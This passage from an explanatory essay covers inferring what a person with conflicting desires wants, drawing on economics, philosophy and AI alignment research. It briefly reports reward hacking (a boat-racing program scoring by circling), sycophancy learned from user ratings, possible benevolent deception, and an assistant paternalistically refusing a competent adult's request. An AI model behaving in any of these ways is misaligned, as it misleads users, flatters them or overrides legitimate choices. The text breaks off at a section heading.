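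The difficulty is that enough rankings can explain any pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues proved that N − 1 rankings are enough when there are N options. To see why, suppose b is an option that the person does not choose from the full menu. For every other option, we can write a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she chooses one of these other options from some menu, the ranking that puts it first explains the choice. If she chooses b, at least one option must be missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first ranks b highest among the available options.

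With ten options there are 1,023 possible menus, and nine rankings can account for whatever a person picks from each of them. As the number of options, N, grows, almost all patterns of choice need the full N − 1 rankings. Kalai and colleagues therefore suggest that an explanation is less meaningful the more rankings it uses.

Counting rankings can still mislead. Explaining the choices of Sen's polite guest, who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, requires three rankings if there are eight slices. Explaining those of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left-right scale requires nearly as many rankings as there are candidates. Kalai and colleagues think the voter may be better explained as trying to balance two opposed considerations, but their method can't represent this because it lets only one ranking govern each choice.

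Models that combine several utility functions in every choice are also very flexible. *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* measures how far a person's behaviour departs from a single ranking and finds that, under certain assumptions, five "reasons" for each "mistake" are generally enough to explain that behaviour.

A model with several parts is testable only if it limits their number and specifies in advance which part will prevail. It also needs evidence about the parts that is independent of the choices it is supposed to explain, such as how long ago the person last ate. May's experiment is a good example because he chose the three criteria himself, and majority voting then predicted only one of the two possible cycles.

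## Can an observer infer what a divided person wants?

An observer may be able to explain a person's choices without knowing how to help her. For example, two explanations may fit a smoker's purchases equally well, even though one implies that she wants more cigarettes and the other that she wants fewer. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in computing, where a program may have to act for someone who never states exactly what she values.

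Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Dulberg and colleagues used, needs a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Good reward functions are hard to write. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a boat-racing game in which a program got a high score by crashing round in circles without ever finishing the course. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program instead observes what a person does and infers the reward function she is pursuing.

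### Optimal apart from random noise

To infer values from behaviour, an observer needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is that people choose the best option apart from random errors, and that they make costly errors less often than cheap ones. In a common version, the probability that a person chooses action a is proportional to

e^(αU(a)),

where U(a) is the action's expected utility. If α is 0 she chooses at random, and the higher α is, the fewer mistakes she makes.

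Suppose a smoker buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten. The odds of buying are 9 to 1, so if α is 1, buying must be worth about 2.2 units (ln 9) more to her than not buying. The observer concludes that she prefers to smoke and that the tenth morning was a mistake. Watching her for another year would only make the observer more confident.

Random errors tend to cancel out over many observations, but temptation pushes a person in the same direction every time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model can predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what they value.

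### Doughnuts and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues built a model that allows for temptation. In their model, a simulated person walks through a small town to find lunch and can choose between a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each meal gives her one utility on arrival and another a step later, and she may discount both hyperbolically.

For example, suppose a doughnut is worth 8 on arrival and −6 afterwards, while the café's meal is worth 2 and then 6. If k is 1 and she starts five steps from the doughnut shop and seven from the café, the doughnut is worth 8/6 − 6/7 = 0.48 to her and the café's meal 2/8 + 6/9 = 0.92, so she sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 8 − 6/2 = 5 and the café's meal, two steps away, is worth 2/3 + 6/4 = 2.17. If she is naive about her future preferences, she doesn't foresee this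 switch, and she goes in for the doughnut. A sophisticated planner would foresee it and might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The program considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and tendency to make random errors, and in whether they are naive or sophisticated. It then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

If someone heads for the café but stops for a doughnut on the way, she either makes many random errors or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut shop, or she would not have set out for it. But she can't value it so much more that she would have resisted the doughnut.

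In the hardest example, the program's data are three lunches. The person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, when she takes the long way round. A model without temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts and can explain the café visit only as random error. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.64) that she prefers the café. This probability is higher if the program's starting assumptions make large random errors less likely.

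A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, so the program has not determined what she wants. But it does not assign a high probability to her wanting doughnuts merely because she eats them more often. An assistant that used this estimate would have reason to ask her before ordering lunch.

### Do people draw the same conclusion?

Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. They first showed 120 participants a person who either stopped for a doughnut on the way to the café or took the long route to avoid the shop. The participants knew she had accurate information about the restaurants and had seen her go to the café twice before. They rated giving in to temptation as the most plausible explanation when she stopped, and avoiding temptation as the most plausible when she took the long route.

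Without this background, 71 other participants gave more varied explanations. Someone who takes the long route might be heading for the noodle shop without knowing it is closed. Someone who passes one doughnut shop and eats at another might not know that the nearer one is open. Participants favoured explanations based on false beliefs and simple preferences over those based on temptation, and the model's results showed the same pattern.

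Another 50 participants saw the three lunches, and 27 of them (54%) thought she preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points (the usual formula for a sample of 50 gives about 14), so people in general may be evenly divided. The result shows that people don't simply assume a person prefers whatever she chooses most often, but it is weak evidence that they infer the opposite.

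Agreement between the program and human judges wouldn't prove either right, because both could rely on the same mistaken assumptions. Evans and colleagues say researchers need other standards for testing such programs.

### Any goal can fit any behaviour

The doughnut model works only because Evans and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of irrationality to allow. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could learn without such decisions. They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They make the problem as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

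The table shows five explanations that would fit everything a smoker does.

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Doing exactly what she does | Perfectly |
| Doing anything except what she does | She always picks the worst option |
| Nothing | She follows a fixed pattern, whatever she values |
| Her health | Well, except when a cigarette is near |
| Damaging her health | As she would if she wanted to protect it and were weak near cigarettes |

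Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner (a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour). The proof takes one line, because a planner could produce the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. More observations can't reveal which reward function is right, since every such explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation.

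When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't solve the problem here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying a planner to a reward function gives the behaviour and takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table need hardly any code beyond a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible.

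The last two explanations are about equally simple, because we can get one from the other by reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back. An assistant therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to protect the smoker's health or damage it.

These results require a programming language in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is *more* complex than the first three, partly because it has to specify each bias in detail. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

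*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this problem with the same one in science. If two scientific theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter which we use in practice. But it matters a great deal which account of the smoker's values an assistant uses, because the assistant will act on those values as well as predict her behaviour.

### Assumptions about human psychology

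People judge each other's desires and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and infer that people share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are likely. The doughnut model contains several, including that a person's tastes stay fixed while her discounting changes their influence.

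An observer could plausibly assume that people's sincere statements are some guide to their values, and so treat the smoker's claim that she wants to quit as evidence that she values her health. But speaking is also behaviour, and each explanation in the table could account for her words as well as her purchases. The observer has to assume that her words are more reliable than her purchases, which isn't always true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions.

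Another approach treats apparent biases as efficient solutions to problems that our ancestors faced. This could limit the range of possible planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that it wrongly assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selects for. A smoker who uses contraception, for example, lowers her chances of reproducing, but she isn't making a mistake about what she wants.

Evidence about the brain could also help, because the theorem concerns an observer who sees only behaviour. Berridge's experiments suggest that craving can grow without an increase in pleasure. If a scan showed this in a smoker, we would have reason to doubt that her purchases reflect how much she enjoys cigarettes. We would still have to assume that enjoyment is a better guide to her values than craving.

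The theorem rules out inference without assumptions, but nobody infers another person's wishes that way, so it is less damaging than it first appears. But an observer can't check the assumptions from behaviour alone, and a divided person's behaviour supports very different conclusions depending on which assumptions the observer makes.

### When the observer knows how she discounts

Suppose the observer knows that the smoker discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and knows exactly how noisy her choices are. Skalse and Abate prove that this may still not be enough to work out what would be best for her to do if she discounted exponentially.

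Suppose a cigarette gives her 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm one period later. At the moment of choice, it is worth 6 − 10/2 = 1 to her. A cigarette that gives her 1 unit of pleasure and no harm is also worth 1. If abstaining is worth 0 and α is 1, she smokes on 73% of occasions in both cases, and no amount of data from this choice will distinguish them. But an exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would value the harmful cigarette at 6 − 0.9 × 10 = −3 and the harmless one at 1, so she should avoid the first and smoke the second.

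Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very general. Their theorem assumes that:

- The person is in a single known environment where every episode ends after a limited number of steps, and her choices make some difference to what happens next.
- She chooses noisily, in the way described earlier, and may be naive, sophisticated or resolute.
- The observer knows how she discounts, how noisy she is and the exact probability of each choice she makes.
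- Her discounting over the first step differs from that of the exponential rule.

Under these conditions, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under the exponential rule. If the two ways of discounting differ only after the first step, a companion theorem shows that the same problem arises in at least one environment.

The smoker's choices in another situation could distinguish the two cases in the example. If she had to decide one period in advance, the harmful cigarette would be worth 6/2 − 10/3 = −0.33 to her and the harmless one 1/2. She would usually refuse the first and accept the second, so a preference reversal would be informative. But if we add this advance choice to the environment, the theorem applies again, and we will be unable to tell some other pair of reward functions apart. We can't learn from the theorem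 how plausible the alternatives are. An observer who knows from medical research that cigarettes are harmful can reject the second case without watching the smoker.

Cao, Wu and Xu (2024), in *Inference of Utilities and Time Preference in Sequential Decision-Making*, are more optimistic about a narrower problem. They consider a client who divides her wealth between a stock and a bond and decides how much to spend. They give sufficient conditions for an automated adviser to infer her utility functions and how she discounts the future, even if she doesn't discount exponentially.

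This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, because Cao and colleagues restrict what the client can value. She cares only about her spending and, in the version with a fixed end date, her final wealth, and she always prefers more of each. She also follows an optimal plan without error, which many investors presumably don't. The learning algorithm that Cao and colleagues tested assumes exponential discounting, so their examples don't show that an adviser could recover hyperbolic discounting in practice.

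### Mistakes can be informative

A perfectly rational person may reveal less about her values than someone who makes mistakes. She always chooses tea over coffee, whether she prefers it by 1 unit or by 3. A noisy chooser with α at 1 picks tea 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strongly she prefers tea.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this idea on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function and so they could not have checked their answers. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and hyperbolic discounting, in small artificial environments. When the program inferring the reward function knew exactly how each simulated person was irrational, every kind of irrationality except one modelled on loss aversion could make that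 function easier to infer than a rational person's.

A similar effect appeared in a simulated driving task in which some drivers cared more about speed than others. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between the same two cars, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Those who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Observing this second group removed about half of the program's uncertainty about their preferences.

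These benefits disappear if the observer misunderstands the irrationality. When Chan and colleagues' program treated people's systematic irrationality as random noise, it sometimes did worse than if it had kept its initial guess. A rough model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a program that knew the type of irrationality but not its degree still did much better than one that assumed random noise.

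This is encouraging for anyone who already has good evidence about human psychology, but it doesn't overcome Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because Chan and colleagues gave the program the correct model of each person, which an observer can't infer from behaviour alone.

### The host who refills the crisps

Online platforms infer what huge numbers of people want from their behaviour. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare these platforms to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might assume that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping that someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the host would have been right to refill it.

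Kleinberg and colleagues model a user who views one item after another, such as short videos. She has an impulsive system, which simply moves on to the next item if the present one appeals to it, and a reflective system, which looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. The impulsive system is closer to a drive than to a subagent. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective system while she is still interested.
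- W is the value of what she could be doing elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested.
- p is the "moreishness" of the content, the chance that an item's appeal to impulse carries her on to the next.

Her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and she gains v − W from each of them. Impulse then keeps her on the platform for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs her W. If she visits, the average length of her session is

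1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and her average net utility is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

She stays away if the second figure would be negative. The table shows what happens when v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will accept | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
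| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

A session of ten items can therefore give her a net utility of 10 or zero, and the platform can't tell which from the session's length. If a platform can change only the moreishness of its content, the level that maximises session length always leaves the user with zero net utility. If the content is even slightly more moreish than that, she stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

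Moreishness isn't always harmful. Content that appeals more to impulse may also be more enjoyable on reflection, and some increase in both can then benefit the user. The platform in this model tries to make users happy, but fails because it treats what they do as what they want. Advertising revenue may give real platforms a further reason to prefer long sessions.

The model assumes that the reflective system's preferences are the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the data on session length can't confirm it.

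### Return visits

A platform might learn more from whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, proposed in 2024 that a visit can make someone more likely to return in two ways. Impulse has a strong effect that fades quickly, and real usefulness has a weaker effect that lasts. At a time t after a visit, the visit adds

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t)

to the rate at which she returns. The first term represents impulse and the second usefulness, a₁ and a₂ depend on what she saw, and b₁ is larger than b₂.

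If a₁ and a₂ are both 0.25, b₁ is 4 and b₂ is 1, impulse adds 1 to the rate immediately after the visit and usefulness adds 0.25. One unit of time later, impulse adds 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.09. A platform that knows when people return after seeing different content can use this pattern to separate the two effects.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the separation is possible if the two effects fade at different rates, users see sufficiently varied content, and what they see does not depend on when they visited before. Many real systems may violate the last condition, because they choose content partly based on earlier visits.

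In simulations, the method recovered both sets of preferences, and recommendations based on estimated usefulness gave users the highest possible utility. When impulsive and useful content differed even slightly more than usual, recommendations based on engagement gave users only about half that utility. But Agarwal and colleagues generated the data from their own model, so the simulations show only that the method works if its assumptions are true. The method could not distinguish the two effects when they faded at the same rate.

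This method could mistake addiction for usefulness. If a smoker returns to the same shop every morning for thirty years, a shopkeeper using the method might conclude that cigarettes are extremely useful to the smoker. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction. They cite evidence that people tend to keep using services that benefit them. That evidence supports the method on average, but not for the people whose motives conflict most.

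### Assistants trained on approval

Chatbots raise a similar problem when developers train them on users' immediate ratings. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit asks a chatbot whether one cigarette would matter. She may rate an answer that excuses the cigarette higher than one that reminds her of her resolution. If she does, training that rewards high ratings will teach the chatbot to give more excuses. Researchers call this tendency to flatter or agree with users sycophancy.

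In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI had made several changes at once.

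Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported experiments in which people considered personal conflicts with the help of AI. Sycophantic answers made participants more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the same model again. This is a problem for inferring what people want from return visits as well as from ratings, since flattery can increase both.

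These results show that people can approve of answers that make a quarrel harder to settle. They don't show that the approval was impulsive, because someone might still prefer the flattering answer after careful thought. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate the same answers again weeks later, when those people know how the quarrel turned out. But a lower rating might reflect that new information rather than a conflict between impulse and considered preference.

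## Which of a person's conflicting preferences should count?

On Sunday a smoker gives her cigarettes to a friend and tells him not to give them back on Monday, however much she begs. On Monday she begs for them. The friend has to decide which request to obey, even though she told him what she wanted both times and he doesn't have to infer it from her behaviour.

The economist Thomas Schelling quotes a famous request of this kind in *The intimate contest for self-command*. In the *Odyssey*, Circe tells Odysseus that to hear the Sirens' song and survive, he must have his crew tie him to the ship, and tie him tighter if he begs them to free him.

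Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, considers a harsher case from a film of *Moby Dick*. A whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while a blacksmith sears the stump with a red-hot iron. Ahab knows what will happen if they leave the wound alone, but he begs them not to burn him. They ignore him, and he later shows no resentment.

Schelling first thought this an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would thank the sailors afterwards. Then he began to doubt what his thanks would prove, since he would give them after the pain was over and might take them back if his other leg needed burning too. He concluded that he couldn't tell whether saving a life, even his own, is worth an hour of extreme pain, any more than he could weigh one person's pain against another person's survival. He sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but not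 on the basis of any such comparison.

People who discuss the smoker are biased too. Schelling observed that he wrote only when he was awake, so nobody spoke for the self that would rather stay in bed. He had also given up smoking and preferred people near him not to smoke. He thought some attempts to quit are so likely to fail that giving in would be better than struggling.

The friend might try to identify the smoker's authentic self. Schelling mentions the philosopher Jon Elster's proposal to choose the self that plans ahead and tries to restrain the other. That favours Sunday's smoker, but the man who takes long solitary drives so that he can smoke is planning too. Schelling suspected that the search for one authentic self is a mistake. A patient may beg to die every night and be relieved every day that nobody complied. If both wishes are authentic, whoever looks after him has to treat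 them fairly rather than look for the real one.

Schelling described American law as generally giving priority to a person's current wishes over earlier ones. A woman can't authorise a weight-loss camp to hold her after she asks to leave, though she can agree to pay only if it persuades her to stay. Schelling saw this as a gap in the law, because freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. But he also saw dangers in enforcing private vows. The wrong self might make the vow first, or an employer might demand a "voluntary" vow. A smoker who had sworn off cigarettes might learn that she was dying anyway and no longer have a reason to abstain.

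### Desires about desires

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described how people can have preferences about which of their desires they act on, regardless of how strong those desires are. The smoker wants both to smoke and to abstain. She may also have a higher-order preference that the desire to abstain be the one that moves her. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, Frankfurt called someone with no such preferences a "wanton", who does not care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does care, and takes the drug while wishing he would act on his desire to abstain.

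Frankfurt developed his idea to explain free will, but it suggests that the friend should act on the desire that the smoker wants to be moved by. The friend would keep the cigarettes from an unwilling smoker and return them to one who was glad to be addicted.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that higher-order preferences are only more desires, so adding them to the conflict doesn't show why any of them should have authority. On Monday, for instance, the smoker may wish that she worried less about her health. She then has two conflicting higher-order preferences, and adding a third level would only raise the same question of which should count. Frankfurt thought a person could stop the regress by identifying decisively with one desire. But if a decisive commitment is what matters, she could commit directly to abstaining and wouldn't need higher-order preferences.

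Higher-order preferences can also favour the more harmful desire. Schelling mentions girls with anorexia, whose fear of fat has become a phobia. Such a girl may want her wish to stay thin to override her hunger, but few people would take that as a reason to help her starve.

Watson preferred to give authority to a person's values, meaning her judgements about what is good. This works for the akratic smoker, who buys cigarettes while believing she shouldn't. It doesn't help the friend if her judgement changes too, and by Monday she sincerely thinks one cigarette would be worth it.

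### Choices that she never contradicts

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2009 that only the choices a person makes consistently should count. On their account, X is better for her than Y if she never chooses Y when X is available, whatever the time of day, her mood or the way someone presents the options.

Suppose the smoker ranks three plans for Monday as follows:

- On Sunday: no cigarettes, one cigarette, twenty cigarettes
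- On Monday: one cigarette, twenty cigarettes, no cigarettes

She prefers one cigarette to twenty on both days, so one is better for her than twenty. But her preferences conflict on whether one is better than none. The friend therefore knows that he shouldn't return the whole packet, but not whether to give her one cigarette.

With the average present bias (β = 0.75), she changes her mind on Monday if on Sunday she valued the cigarette at between 75% and 100% of the value of abstaining. The rule gives no answer in that range, so it settles only the choices about which she is not in conflict. If an unexpected craving doubles the cigarette's value on Monday, the range starts at 37.5% instead.

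Bernheim and Rangel would narrow the gap by discarding choices that rest on a mistake. They had argued in 2004 that drug use is often a mistake, because cues such as a familiar smell can trigger it whatever the person prefers. Berridge's finding that wanting can grow without liking gives this some support. But a smoker who knows the risks and enjoys the cigarette isn't clearly mistaken, so we would need another reason to discard her Monday choice.

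Micah Carroll and colleagues have considered a similar rule for AI systems that may change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, explain that under this rule a policy must be at least as good as inaction when judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Inaction always passes, so they expect the rule to recommend it often. In the smoker's case, though, inaction favors one of her preferences over the other, depending on who holds the packet. While her friend holds it, doing nothing carries out Sunday's request, but if she held it, doing nothing would let her smoke.

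### What would she want if she knew more?

Ideal-adviser theories replace the smoker's actual preferences with those of an improved version of her. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for her is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully informed and rational. This adviser takes the smoker's actual condition into account, so she could want the smoker to use nicotine patches even though she might not need them herself.

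Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He intended the AI to act only where these wishes agree.

More knowledge helps someone who picks the wrong box because he is mistaken about which one contains a diamond, but the smoker already knows what cigarettes do. We would have to improve something else about her, such as her patience. Yudkowsky appeals to the people we wish we were, but this relies on higher-order preferences, so Watson's objection to them applies here too.

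Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that different ways of idealising a person can lead to different values, and that nothing about the person necessarily singles out one of them as correct. In the earlier example, a cigarette gives the smoker 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of harm one period later, with k at 1. The table shows how three idealised versions of her would judge the cigarette if abstaining is otherwise worth 0.

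| Improvement | Value of smoking | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Fully informed | 6 − 10/2 = 1 | Smoke |
| Fully informed, and gives the future equal weight | 6 − 10 = −4 | Abstain |
| As above, but also counts relief from craving as worth 5 | 6 + 5 − 10 = 1 | Smoke |

Each idealised version of a smoker could claim to represent what she would want on reflection. We might ask another idealised version which of them to trust, but we would first have to decide how to idealise that one. Carlsmith concludes that people may have to choose, to some extent, which of their possible selves to trust.

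The objection is weaker when the stakes strongly favour one choice. If the harm were above 12 units, all three advisers would tell her to abstain, and if it were below 6, all three would let her smoke. Idealisation, like Bernheim and Rangel's rule, is most useful when the answers agree.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

In a 2016 article, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden deny that removing a person's errors must reveal consistent preferences. They criticise economists who treat a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. A customer in a cafeteria might take cake if it is at the front of the counter and fruit otherwise. Even with perfect information, attention and self-control, she might feel more like cake when she sees it first. Her reasoning would contain no error, so there may be no fact about which she "really" prefers.

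The smoker may be similar. Even when she is calm and well informed, she might want a cigarette with her coffee on Monday and not want one on Sunday afternoon. None of the evidence about the brain shows that it stores a consistent ranking beneath these changes.

Sugden proposes to protect people's opportunities instead of their preferences. On his view, a person does better if she can get more of the things she might want and be willing to pay for, whatever she turns out to want. The smoker should be able to buy both cigarettes and nicotine patches. He holds her equally responsible for Sunday's resolution and Monday's purchase, and nobody has to decide which one expresses her true self.

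This rule is attractive for markets but harder to apply to a box that she can lock until Tuesday. If a shop sells her the box, she gains the opportunity to lock it on Sunday but loses the opportunity to open it on Monday. Sugden doubts that many people want to restrain themselves in this way, and the commitment experiments partly support him, since people often accept commitment contracts by mistake and seldom pay much for them. But some people do want to change what they will do later, and counting their opportunities doesn't settle which of the two matters more.

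### How proposals for AI take sides

Anyone who designs an assistant that can order cigarettes has to answer the friend's question, or the training data will determine what the assistant does. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, draw on the law on fiduciaries, such as doctors and trustees, who owe loyalty and care to the people they serve. An obedient fiduciary follows instructions, while a best-interests fiduciary uses more discretion. Benthall and Shekman favour best interests, because users can't foresee everything a complex system might do. For example, an email provider might briefly keep a deleted message in case the user deleted it by accident.

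They also discuss an argument that a fiduciary may have a duty to correct preferences that are inconsistent over time. A system could learn what a person finds rewarding and then recommend what she would choose if she were more patient. It would accept the smoker's own estimates of pleasure and harm but discount the future less than she does, so it would usually favor what she wanted on Sunday. Recommending is much milder than refusing, because she could still order the cigarettes after hearing the advice.

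Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes four things that alignment could mean if a mind is made of interacting parts:

- The AI follows what the person approves of, without asking questions. Only the outcome of her inner conflict then counts.
- The AI also asks her questions, which can give some parts more influence than others.
- The AI models her whole mind, including the way its parts settle their disagreements.
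- The AI tries to do what she wants it to do, and has to work out for itself what that means.

A smoker might say yes to "Would you like a cigarette?" and no to "Do you want to be smoking in ten years?", so an assistant that chooses the question can influence which preference prevails. Modelling her whole mind avoids this, but Kulveit worries that if the AI gives the model more computing power than she has, some parts may gain more than others and the balance between them may shift. If the AI is left to work out what she wants, there could be several stable answers. Kulveit offers his picture of the mind as made of several parts as a best guess, and the evidence for such parts is weak. His point about questions doesn't depend on that picture, since a single agent can also give inconsistent answers.

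Kanwal and Tran make inner harmony a requirement. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. If Dₜ measures how much the layers disagree at time t, the system must keep

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …

below a fixed limit, where γ determines how much later conflict counts.

Suppose the smoker would smoke with probability 0.9 if she acted only on her wants, and with probability 0.1 if she acted only on her values. One measure of disagreement that Kanwal and Tran suggest, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is symmetric. It falls to zero if the first probability drops to 0.1 or if the second rises to 0.9. The requirement would therefore allow an assistant to make her stop caring about her health.

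Kanwal and Tran plainly don't intend this. In their own example, a person restores harmony by changing a practical goal to fit a deeper commitment. They also limit how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, forbid it to make her factual beliefs less accurate, and require that she endorse the result at the end. Under these rules, an assistant couldn't tell the smoker that cigarettes are safe. But if it slowly weakened her concern for health without saying anything false, she might well endorse the result. A strict limit on influence would prevent that, but it could also stop the assistant from helping her quit. Kanwal and Tran accept that comparing the system's influence with what would happen without it is inadequate for addiction, and that their requirements involve moral choices.

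Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of the preferences their behavior reveals. Their system aims at competence, which they judge by results, and it must also be accurate, honest and lawful. Most of their examples concern whole societies, such as those where people tolerate bribery, but they also apply the idea to someone who scrolls late into the night and wishes she didn't.

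A system like this wouldn't tell the smoker that one cigarette is harmless just to win her approval, but it is less clear what result it should aim for. Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine how to measure success, and where people dispute the goal, they treat the choice as a legitimate difference in values. The smoker, however, disagrees with herself about the goal. Good advice would keep her off cigarettes if her goal is to quit, but might not if it is to enjoy the morning.

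Kazeev and Phan's honesty requirement helps more. A system judged only by results could learn to deceive people for their own good, for instance by telling the smoker that a single cigarette will ruin her lungs. They forbid such lies even when the lies work. They also criticise coherent extrapolated volition because idealised people might approve of a well-meant deception. An honest assistant can still choose what to emphasise, as a doctor does.

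### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that refuses to order cigarettes for a competent adult may be treating her like a child. She knows the risks and may value the pleasure more than the assistant's designers do. The designers could also be wrong about her, and a mistake in a widely used assistant would affect far more people than one friend's mistake. A company might even describe its own interests as its users' aspirations.

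Defenders of such an assistant can reply that obeying Monday's request also takes a side, because it defeats Sunday's. Kazeev and Phan make a similar point about products that profit from impulses. The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that every way of taking sides is equally acceptable. The smoker asked her friend to refuse her, so he is following one of her own instructions when he keeps the packet. An assistant that refuses only because its designers disapprove of smoking has no such instruction from her.

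The reason she gives on Monday matters too. If she has just learned that she is dying, she has a reason to smoke that she would probably have accepted on Sunday, and the friend should return the packet. If her only reason is that she badly wants a cigarette, she foresaw that craving when she asked him to refuse. Schelling raises the hardest case, in which a person says she could not have known beforehand how bad the suffering would be. This claim is more convincing from someone quitting for the first time than from someone who has been through withdrawal before.

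Schelling points out that governments often guard against rash decisions by requiring a delay. An assistant could do the same by waiting an hour and then ordering the cigarettes only if she still wanted them. This would favour Sunday's wish whenever the craving passed within the hour, but would leave the decision to her.

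## Does inner conflict make value specification for AI harder or less demanding?

An assistant that delays an order for cigarettes handles one conflict that its designers know about. A system that helped someone plan her career, health and friendships would face many more, including some she had never mentioned. Its designers would have to specify what counts as good for her, either by writing it down or by having the system learn it. Inner conflict could make this harder, because she has no finished set of values for the system to copy. It could also make the task less demanding, since the system wouldn't have to match her values exactly if no exact set exists.

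### The case for each view

Suppose a woman wants to succeed at work and to spend time with her friends, but has never settled how much of one she would give up for the other. More observation won't reveal a trade-off she hasn't settled, and an AI system can't identify which of her choices were mistakes without further assumptions. Its designers could choose a procedure for reconciling her motives, but different procedures, such as weighted sums and vetoes, can lead to different results.

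A person may not be able to resolve her conflicting preferences by removing inconsistencies one at a time. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices a problem with oranges and decides to value them the same as pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that repairs usually work better than this, but doesn't know.

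A capable system adds two dangers. It could satisfy her ambition so thoroughly that she loses her friends. It could also change which motive is stronger, for instance by making her care less about her friends.

On the other hand, people already help one another without resolving each other's inner conflicts. A man can arrange a good birthday dinner for a colleague without knowing how she ranks every restaurant in town. He needs to avoid a few things she would hate, and he can ask her if he isn't sure. Many dinners would suit her ambition, her friendships and her appetite well enough, and there may be no fact about which is best.

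### Four plans for a weekend

A small example shows what is right in each view. Suppose an assistant can arrange one of four weekends for her:

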